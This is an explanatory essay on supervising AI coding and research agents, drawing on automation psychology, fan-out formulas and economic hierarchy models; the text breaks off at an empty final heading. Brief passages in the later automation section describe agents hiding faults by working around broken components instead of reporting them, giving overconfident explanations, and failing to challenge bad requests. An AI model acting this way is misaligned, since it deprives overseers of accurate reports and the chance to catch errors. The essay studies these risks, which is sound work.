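# How professional roles change when people supervise AI collaborators in technical work

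## What it means to supervise AI in technical work

Supervising AI in technical work means setting goals for AI systems that do most of the hands-on work, judging what they produce and stepping in when they go wrong. Software developers spend a growing part of the day this way, and the practice has spread to mathematics and AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The engineer Annie Vella named directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work", a term that Fowler (2026) adopted in *Fragments*, a column for programmers.

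The AI systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose or computer code on request. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers once and waits, an AI agent receives a goal and takes many steps towards it, using tools, without a human instruction for each step. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on the software profession, describes the loop an agent follows. The agent takes in an observation, such as an error message, and combines it with the goal and what it has stored from earlier steps. It then picks an action, carries it out with a tool, takes in the result and repeats the process.

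### One feature, three arrangements

A small company might run a web service that sends customers their bills. Customers want a button that downloads all their past invoices in one file. Someone has to decide what the file contains and how far back it goes, write the code that fetches the invoices from the database, put the button on the page, test everything and release it. Customers must be able to download only their own invoices, a requirement that is easy to leave unstated.

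| Step | Autocomplete | Constant dialogue with a chatbot | Delegation to several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the feature must do | Developer | Developer, often after talking through options | Developer, in a written specification |
| Decide how to build it | Developer | Developer and chatbot, turn by turn | Agents, within limits the developer sets |
| Write the code | Developer, accepting some suggested lines | Chatbot drafts, developer edits | Agents |
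| Check it | Developer, line by line | Developer, draft by draft | Agents test and review; developer inspects the result |
| Answer for it | Developer | Developer | Developer |

With autocomplete, the developer types and the tool suggests the next few lines. Suppose it suggests a database query that looks up invoices by number without checking whose they are. The developer is already reading that part of the code and has to accept the query before it enters the program. A tired developer may accept it anyway, but has only that one suggestion to check.

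A developer working with a chatbot describes a feature, gets back a complete function, runs it, pastes in the error message, rewrites part of the code by hand and asks what could go wrong. Either the developer or the chatbot may bring up a missing check during this exchange. After twenty turns, it is hard to say which of them designed the query in the function.

In the third arrangement, the developer writes a page of specification and starts three agents, one for the database code, one for the web page, and one to write tests and review the other two agents' work. An hour later, the agents deliver a finished change and report that every test passes. The tests pass because each one logs in as a customer and requests that customer's own invoices, and the specification did not mention other customers' invoices. The flaw is now one missing condition in several hundred lines of code that the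 developer did not write. The developer might find it by reading all of that code or by asking what a dishonest customer would try.

If the invoices leak, the developer and the company are answerable in every column. Alenezi argues that responsibility does not shrink as agents do more, but shifts towards oversight and ownership of the outcome. That is sound as a description of who is held accountable. Alenezi also concedes that the law and ethics are unsettled when an agent proposes and a human approves, especially when a supplier changes the underlying model without telling anyone.

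### Delegation and the two models

Delegation means giving an agent a task and letting it choose how to do the work. Asking a chatbot for a function and then reworking it does not meet this definition, because the developer still decides how the function is written.

The definition depends on the difference between planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions settle what to do and what counts as done, for instance that the result should be one file of seven years of invoices, visible only to their owner. Execution decisions settle how to do it, such as which query to use and in what order to build the parts. Engineers also say an agent is "planning" when it breaks a goal into steps, but those steps are execution decisions. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents that derive a project plan from a written specification, generate the code and check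 it against the specification, while people define the goals, constraints, quality requirements and responsibilities. Gaps in the specification are harder to classify. When nobody wrote down who may see which invoices, the agents made a planning decision by default, and the developer had delegated more than intended.

In the cyborg model, a person and an AI work in continuous back-and-forth, so their contributions are hard to separate. Researchers who studied management consultants gave the word this sense. The developer using the chatbot fits this model. In the supervisory hierarchy, people set goals and handle exceptions, agents carry out the work, and some agents may check others. An exception is a problem that an agent cannot solve and passes up to a supervisor. For example, if the database agent finds that the oldest invoices are in an archive it has no permission to open, it reports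 this, and the developer decides whether customers need them. Autocomplete fits neither model well, because the exchange is constant but the developer makes nearly every decision.

The models differ in how often the person and the AI exchange work, and in who holds authority. A cyborg trades work with the AI every minute or so, and authority over execution shifts between them implicitly. In a hierarchy, exchanges cluster at the start, at the end and when exceptions arise, and someone must specify in advance which decisions the agents may make alone. Alenezi describes companies extending that authority in stages. At first the agent only proposes and a human decides, then it acts but stops for approval before consequential steps, and later it acts freely within set permissions. Frequency of exchange and authority can vary separately, since a supervisor can check in every two minutes and still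 leave each execution decision to the agent.

How often a supervisor needs to check an agent's work depends partly on how errors accumulate. If a task takes *n* steps in a row and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. In Alenezi's example, a 95% success rate per step over 20 steps gives about 36%. Alenezi treats this as an upper bound, because one error can cause others. But the formula leaves out recovery. An agent that runs the tests after each change can notice a broken step and redo it, and an agent that completes very long tasks presumably does this often. The formula fits better for errors that no test reveals, like the missing invoice check, and human checkpoints are useful mainly for catching those.

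Some practitioners want to stop having people review code. Fowler relays Ankit Jain's argument that people could not keep up with code review even when other people wrote the code, and that they should now define acceptance criteria and leave the inspection to automatic checks and adversarial verification. Fowler is uneasy with this, partly because criteria in ordinary language are wordy and ambiguous. The invoice button example gives some support to both views, because an agent told to attack the feature might well find the leak, but acceptance criteria would catch it only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

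Fowler also reports two informal ladders of AI use. The one by the programmer Steve Yegge has eight levels. Near the bottom, an agent asks permission before it runs each tool. Further up, the developer stops requiring permission, then runs three to five agents in parallel, then manages ten or more by hand, and finally builds a program to direct them. Yegge regards managing ten or more by hand as close to the limit of a developer's span of control, the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor can handle. Fowler doubts that either ladder is accurate but finds both useful for seeing how differently people work.

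People move up and down the ladder during a working day rather than climbing it and staying up. A developer may delegate the invoice feature in the morning, talk through a puzzling fault with a chatbot after lunch and then correct one line by hand. Fowler's reason for editing by hand is that, at his best, he finds changing the code easier than explaining the change to a chatbot.

### What agents can do now

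METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and finds that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, but their judgement lags behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and the staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from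 "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the earlier figures were calculated. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

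A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers came to each task without prior context, like a new hire or a contractor, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can score. The horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can take over 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. The 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks near that length. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A supervisor therefore has to learn which tasks an agent can do reliably, and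 the average will not help much with that.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the November tasks are mostly estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

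Results from actual workplaces are lower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. In OpenAI's figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on the training of new models but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. A 46% success rate on such tasks suggests a time horizon of a few hours, not 27. Faisal also reports a lower estimate by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam puts real-world horizons at about 16 minutes and nine minutes for an 80% success rate, where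 METR's chart would imply horizons 33 to 41 times as long. The size of the gap depends on whose tasks are counted, but the workplace results are consistently lower, and people still have plenty to supervise.

### Why older studies date quickly

Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how hard it is even for a METR researcher to keep pace with AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for the leading model had risen from about five hours to about 12, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then thought the January forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure, based on a different set of tasks, was close to the original guess.

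New AI models can come out faster than most studies of working life get from design to publication, which is a serious problem for research on how people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models from the first half of 2026, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. In this one pilot, on one task, runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of human work to match the result that runs with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours.

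An experiment from early 2025 tested tools with a horizon of about an hour. Its participants could have had autocomplete and a chatbot, but were unlikely to have had a team of agents that could build the invoice feature unattended, so its results bear more on the cyborg model than on the hierarchy. Alenezi accordingly treats the measured effects as "time-stamped snapshots". Some findings will probably hold for longer than others. A percentage gain in speed is specific to the tool tested, but a finding about how people's attention drifts when they watch a machine may last longer, because people have changed less than the tools.

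### Skills, status and job design

Supervising AI may change a person's skills, status and job design. Skills are what the person can do, and deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. Status is the person's rank, pay and recognition as an expert. Job design is how a job combines tasks, authority, responsibility and feedback. One of these can improve while another gets worse. The developer with three agents may gain rank as a kind of manager while slowly getting worse at writing database queries, and the company may or may not have made time in the job for reading what the agents produce.

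The evidence on these outcomes comes from theory, experiments, usage records and surveys. Theory can establish what would follow from certain assumptions, for example about the time and effort needed to check work, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments that randomly assign people to tools can establish that a tool caused a difference, usually on short tasks and with the tools available at the time. Usage records can show what people handed over to AI and how the sessions went, but seldom what the same people would have done without it. Surveys can show how people see their own time, satisfaction and standing, though people are not always good judges of how fast they work.

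## What research on automation predicts for human supervisors

For decades before anyone delegated programming to an AI agent, engineers and psychologists studied people who supervise machines, including pilots using autopilot, operators of chemical plants and power stations, and people who direct robots. Some of their findings depend on the machinery, but many concern human memory and attention, which have not changed since.

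### The supervisor's cycle

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person gives a computer a goal, and the computer makes the continual small adjustments needed to reach it. For example, a pilot sets an altitude, and the autopilot measures and corrects any drift from it. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), the engineer Thomas Sheridan listed the person's remaining tasks: plan, teach the machine by giving it commands, monitor it, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. He expected one supervisor to run several machines, which he likened to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

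*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) presents Sheridan's account as five stages. The examples below apply them to a flight and to the invoice feature from the previous section.

| Stage | Pilot with an autopilot | Developer with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Choose a route that avoids a storm | Decide what the invoice file contains and who may download it |
| Teach | Enter the heading and altitude | Write the specification and start the agents |
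| Monitor | Compare the instruments with the plan | Read progress reports and test results |
| Intervene | Enter a new heading, or fly by hand | Correct the instructions, or edit the code |
| Learn | Leave more room around storms next time | Put access rules in the next specification |

Two loops connect the stages. The inner loop runs from Intervene back to Teach and can repeat many times in one task. For example, the developer might give an agent access to the archive of old invoices and let it continue. The outer loop runs from Intervene through Learn to Plan, where the developer applies lessons to later work. A developer who skips the outer loop will correct the same mistake in every project. Park and colleagues revised the cycle into seven stages after watching developers work with agents.

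Every stage relies on the supervisor's mental model, an internal picture of what the machine is doing and why. Sheridan distinguishes how specific this picture is from how well it matches the truth, which he calls calibration. If a system could be in any of 16 states, someone who is certain which one it is in has four bits of knowledge on his measure. Someone who gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each has 2.5 bits. Because the measure ignores whether the belief is true, a developer who is sure that the agents checked who owns each invoice scores higher than a doubtful colleague, but is worse calibrated if the check is missing.

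### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave people badly prepared for the work that remains. She described a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong that ordinary actions may not fix, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

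Automation also removes the practice that builds manual control skill. An experienced plant operator moves the output to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may respond like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace it. The plants she described still had former manual operators at the controls. She feared that the systems were "riding on their skills" and that the next generation would not have those skills. The equivalent worry in software is about developers who start their careers supervising agents and never write much code themselves.

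Taking over also requires knowing the current situation. Manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for that. A developer who reads several hundred lines of an agent's code for the first time during a service failure is in a similar position.

The remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display on which very little happened for no more than about half an hour. Alarms can do the watching, but then someone must notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check, in real time, a computer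 that decides faster and weighs more factors, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether the operator's judgement of those decisions can be trusted, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring them "an impossible task".

She expected status and job satisfaction to suffer too. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. A monitoring job can be boring and carry heavy responsibility, yet offer no chance to acquire the skills it requires. Workers who lose the skilled part of a job may hold on to high pay as the last sign of their former status. The evidence for this part of the argument is thin, consisting of an anecdote and a preliminary correlational study, but it suggests that pay and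 job titles could stay the same for some time while the skill behind them disappears.

Some experiments in Bainbridge's review found benefits from automation. In a complex cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. With the autopilot on, pilots reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, probably because the autopilot freed them to think about other things. So automation may help or harm a supervisor's thinking, depending on how the person uses the freed attention. Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults. Operators of more reliable systems may need more of this training because they get less practice on the job.

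### Losing track and trusting too much

Later researchers described Bainbridge's concerns in more precise terms. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. People tend to lose it when automation takes over direct control, and they are then slower to notice a failure and take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In an experiment that automated a navigation task, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of working them out, and found that the amount of control people kept made a large difference.

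Supervisors can also lose track of what the automation itself is doing. SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in situation awareness, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot carried out its instruction correctly, but the crew were wrong about what they had instructed it to do.

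Over-reliance takes two related forms. Complacency means checking less because the machine is usually right, and automation bias means favouring its answer over other evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people overseeing AI missed inaccurate outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and others in which they introduced errors of their own. Complacency is not obviously irrational, because if an agent's last fifty changes were sound, a close reading of the next one will probably find nothing. But a reviewer who has stopped expecting errors is more likely to miss a rare one when it occurs.

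People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A developer who mentally rewrites everything an agent produces may likewise save no time.

### How many machines one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It is usually written as

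fan-out = 1 + NT/IT

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and IT, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to put it right. If a robot runs for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the person can attend to three other robots while it runs. The "plus one" is the original robot, which makes four. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the result as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. In a mixed team, each robot must be able to run for as long as the person needs to attend to all the others. One agent that needs help every two minutes can therefore make a team unmanageable, even if the rest run for hours.

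In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.46 robots moving at once when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 when the robots bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 when the robots planned a path around nearby ones. But people intervened sooner than the robots needed. They stepped in when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood therefore had to replace neglect time with the time a robot actually stayed active between commands. Better autonomy frees a supervisor's attention only to the extent that the supervisor trusts it.

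Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89. As a result, the ground the whole team covered per unit of time (fan-out multiplied by speed) rose only from about 7.6 to 8.0. With the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed raised it from about 13 to 24. Faster machines need attention sooner, so one supervisor can handle fewer of them, which offsets part of the gain from speed. The same may be true of AI agents, given how fast they work.

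The basic formula omits the time that machines spend waiting for the person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators who each supervised four simulated drones. A drone that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Adding the waiting time WT changes the formula to

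fan-out = 1 + NT/(IT + WT)

Including waiting time reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused more of the delay than queues. Even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. These percentages come from one simulated military mission and will not carry over to software. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more likely to apply, since a developer with several agents can also overlook one that is stuck. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

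### Why longer runs do not free the supervisor without limit

Under the formula, one person can supervise more agents the longer the agents run, if each interaction takes a fixed time. In the maze experiment, computed interaction effort stayed nearly the same across the three kinds of robot, since the person only had to set a new goal. But an agent's work usually takes more time to review after a longer run, because there is more code and there are more decisions to check.

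In this invented example, a supervisor spends five minutes per interaction reading the report and giving new instructions, plus 0.2 minutes on review for every minute the agent worked. After a 30-minute run, the interaction takes 11 minutes, so fan-out is 1 + 30/11, or about 3.7. After a 300-minute run, it takes 65 minutes, so fan-out is 1 + 300/65, or about 5.6.

| Length of unattended run | Fan-out if each interaction takes 5 minutes | Fan-out if review grows with the run |
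|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 3.7 |
| 300 minutes | 61 | 5.6 |
| 3,000 minutes | 601 | 5.96 |

If *a* is the fixed time and *r* is the review time per minute of agent work, fan-out is 1 + NT/(*a* + *r*NT). As runs get longer, *a* matters less and fan-out approaches 1 + 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.2, the limit is six agents. Eliminating the five-minute fixed time would not raise that limit, but halving *r* would raise it to 11.

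The figure of six agents also applies only to a supervisor who never pauses. If the supervisor is busy only 70% of the time, it falls to 4.2. If finished work waits an average of 35 minutes before the supervisor reviews it, the 300-minute runs support four agents instead of 5.6. A developer who runs ten agents, near Yegge's limit for managing them by hand, can spend less than seven seconds reviewing each minute of agent work, even with no other duties.

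The assumption that review time grows in proportion to run length could be wrong in either direction. Review time might grow more slowly if automatic tests keep review short. But later parts of a long piece of work depend on earlier ones, and a reviewer may have to check them against each other, which would make review time grow faster. If 0.001 minutes times the square of the run length in minutes is added to the review time in the example, fan-out peaks at about 3.9, for runs of about 70 minutes, and then declines. Longer runs may also need longer instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing the orders could take so much effort that the robot needs more attention overall than a simpler one. Similarly, a developer who writes a ten-page specification to avoid interruptions may spend more time on it than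 the interruptions would have taken.

### How far the predictions carry over to AI agents

A coding agent that has finished its work usually waits, whereas an unattended drone may crash. A developer can read the agent's result at any pace, run it and throw it away, so the half-hour limit on vigilance applies mainly to people who watch agents work live. This is an advantage, since Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The advantage disappears when an agent's actions are hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the examples of deleting a database and emailing someone outside the organisation, and argues for stricter controls on such tasks.

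AI agents also choose their own methods, which makes the supervisor's mental model of them harder to maintain. Sheridan's machines, as Park and colleagues point out, largely carried out goals or instructions that people had specified. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Few companies will want to slow their agents down so that people can follow them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that an agent with a memory may not behave the same from one week to the next, so what a supervisor learned about it can go out of date. They argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation among agents also increase the supervisor's load and leave less time to intervene, though they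 did not test this on operators.

Unlike an ordinary autopilot, an agent can explain what it did, which should shorten the time people spend in each interaction working out where things stand. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that explanations may not be reliable enough, and that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. People may also learn less from an explanation that is too easy to read. Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they had to think about its meaning, and wonders how much operators learn from a display they can take in without thinking. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a fluent summary of a code change may have little knowledge to draw on when the code breaks.

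An agent that can ask for help can report when it is stuck, which addresses the unnoticed problems that caused so much trouble in the drone study. But it can only ask about problems it recognises, and in the invoice example nothing prompted the agents to ask. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents trained to follow instructions and please their users may tend not to challenge a bad request.

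That example also shows the least favourable difference, which is that errors can be harder to see. A pilot can compare the altimeter with the planned altitude, but no instrument displays a missing access check unless somebody has thought to write a test for it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An agent can hide a fault in the same way by working around a broken component instead of reporting it. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include detectable errors, an overseer who is able to find them, and a workable way to intervene. When those conditions are absent, a company can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A more diligent supervisor would not fix this, because the fault is in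 the design of the job.

Detectability varies widely between fields, so the number of agents one person can supervise probably does too. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, where checking takes expensive human labour. In the terms of the worked example, a proof checker brings the review rate close to zero for the steps of a proof. A mathematician could then supervise far more agents than a scientist who must judge whether each experiment was worth running. The mathematician would still have to read the statement of each theorem to check that the agents had proved the intended one.

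## What economic models of hierarchy predict

The fan-out formula takes the supervisor as given and calculates how many machines that person can handle. Economists who model hierarchies also ask who becomes a supervisor, what supervisors and workers earn, and how many layers of management a firm needs. Much of their recent work on AI builds on Luis Garicano's 2000 model, in which workers handle routine problems and pass exceptions to people who know more. These models cover knowledge work in general, and their examples come from law firms, banks and newsrooms as often as from software.

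### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

In Garicano's model, nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone tries to solve it. A worker tries first and asks a solver if the problem is too hard. Workers have to ask rather than consult a manual because much of what solvers know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but cannot fully write it down.

The solver's time limits the span of control. Let *z* be the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and *h* the time a solver needs per question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. While *n* workers handle one problem each, they send up *n*(1 − *z*) questions on average, which take *hn*(1 − *z*) of the solver's time. The solver is fully busy when that equals 1, so

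n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If *h* is 0.25 and *z* is 0.6, ten workers raise four questions per round, each question takes a quarter of the solver's time, and the span is 10. If *z* rises to 0.9, ten workers raise only one question and the span is 40. At 0.95, it is 80. Once a worker is already good, small gains in ability widen the span considerably, which is a reason to expect very wide spans over capable AI agents. But the formula leaves out the time needed to check answers that a worker wrongly believes are right, so it lacks the limit that review time sets on fan-out. It also leaves out planning decisions, since it assumes that problems arrive on their own and the solver deals only with exceptions.

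### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to an economy of this kind. People differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems they can solve, from 0 to 1. They can work alone or join a firm in which one solver helps several workers. AI agents run on rented computing power and all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with that knowledge can do, including a worker's job, while a non-autonomous agent can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some autonomous agents always work alone, and the rent for any agent equals what it would produce working alone.

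AI is "basic" in this model if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. For their graphs, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and set *h* to 0.5 and AI's knowledge to 0.425 (basic) or 0.85 (advanced). Solving their equations with these values gives the figures below, where pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

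| | People who act as solvers | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

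Before AI, everyone with knowledge below 0.76 is a worker. When basic autonomous AI arrives, workers between 0.53 and 0.76 become solvers, and those between 0.425 and 0.53 work alone. The top 30% of the population, most of whom used to help human workers, now supervise AI agents. People who know less than the AI remain workers, but they now ask the new solvers for help. The least knowledgeable person used to ask someone with knowledge of 0.76 and now asks someone with 0.53, so pay at the bottom falls.

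Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. Nobody who knows less than the AI can remain a solver, so people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 become workers. The bottom third of the population now ask AI for help and earn more than before. Pay for the person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's falls in both cases, from 0.58 to 0.43 with basic AI and from 1.00 to 0.85 with advanced AI.

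In the model, AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most. It answers their questions without competing for their jobs, and it is free because there is more of it than anyone can use. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them.

Total output is higher with autonomous AI because an autonomous agent with nobody to advise can work by itself, while an advice-only agent sits idle. But that output includes the income of whoever owns the computing power. In the table, advanced AI raises average pay to 0.87 if it only advises, but only to 0.71 if it is autonomous. For people who live on their wages, higher total output is therefore a weak argument for autonomy.

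The model also separates a supervisor's pay from the size of the team. A firm can pay someone with knowledge *s*, who supervises agents with knowledge *z*, at most

(s − z)/(h(1 − z))

because each agent brings in *s* and costs *z* to rent. A supervisor with a knowledge of 0.96 handles about 3.5 basic agents and earns 1.86, or about 13 advanced agents and earns 1.47. The team almost quadruples, but each agent gains less from the supervisor's help and costs more to rent. A developer who runs a dozen excellent agents could be in this position, with an impressive span of control and shrinking pay.

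Ide and Talamàs acknowledge limits to these results. The most knowledgeable people are certain to gain only if questions are quick enough to answer and AI cannot solve every problem. If AI can solve every problem, they necessarily lose. Nobody is unemployed in the main model, because there is always more work than people and machines can take on. In an extension where there is more computing power than work for it to do, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Most real systems are between fully autonomous and advice-only, so their effects should fall between those of the two cases.

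### Cheaper coordination and fewer layers

Ide and Talamàs allow firms at most two layers and hold the cost of asking for help constant. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, does the reverse, leaving everyone's knowledge alone and letting AI make people easier to coordinate. Each worker takes up a fraction *c* of a manager's capacity, so a manager can coordinate 1/*c* workers. AI lowers that fraction from *c*₀ to

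c = c₀/(1 + γK)

where *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination and *γ* is how well it works.

In Farach's example of a newsroom, *c*₀ is 0.3, so a section editor can coordinate about three reporters. If *K* is 5 and *γ* is 1, the editor could coordinate 20. The editor-in-chief can then oversee all the reporters directly, and the section editors become redundant. By Farach's formula for the total number of managers, a staff of 100 reporters would need about 43 managers before the change and about five after it.

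Who gains depends on whether all managers can use the technology equally well. If AI works as general infrastructure, a manager with half the skill of the best one can coordinate about 18 people, nearly as many as the best manager's 20. If AI mainly amplifies skill, the same manager can coordinate about five, and the best managers take over most of the teams. In Farach's simulations, the pay gap between managers and workers widens in both cases.

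Wider spans are nearly an assumption of this model, because AI's only role in it is to lower coordination costs. Farach suggests that the same equations describe a person directing AI agents, who must prompt each agent, monitor it and integrate its work. That is harder to accept, because a company that adds agents also adds work that someone must direct and check. AI can therefore increase the supervisor's load while lowering coordination costs.

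*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the cost of a human and an AI agent for a given task at each level of a hierarchy. The agent's cost includes a share of its development, its running costs and a charge for the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. In the basic version of the model, whichever is cheaper gets the whole task, so a small change in cost can cause an abrupt switch. Suppose a human reviewer costs $45 per code change and an agent costs $40, made up of $10 plus a $30 risk charge. The agent gets all of the work. If a leak then leads the company to raise the risk charge to $36, the agent costs $46 and the work goes back to the human.

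AI can also make a hierarchy with fewer layers optimal, but the proof requires that a firm with more layers than would be best for humans alone could always remove one without raising its costs. That condition comes close to assuming the result. With fewer layers, each manager must supervise more people on average. A firm with 1,000 line workers needs an average span of 10 if it has three layers of managers, and about 32 if it has two. Middle managers are the most exposed only when savings and feasibility vary across the levels in a particular way.

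Banerjee and colleagues note that their model does not fully describe how exceptions move up the hierarchy or how a firm divides authority and accountability between people and AI. Both are large parts of a technical manager's job. A management layer that looks redundant on cost alone can still be the only one where somebody decides whether to release a risky change.

### Which part of the job AI removes

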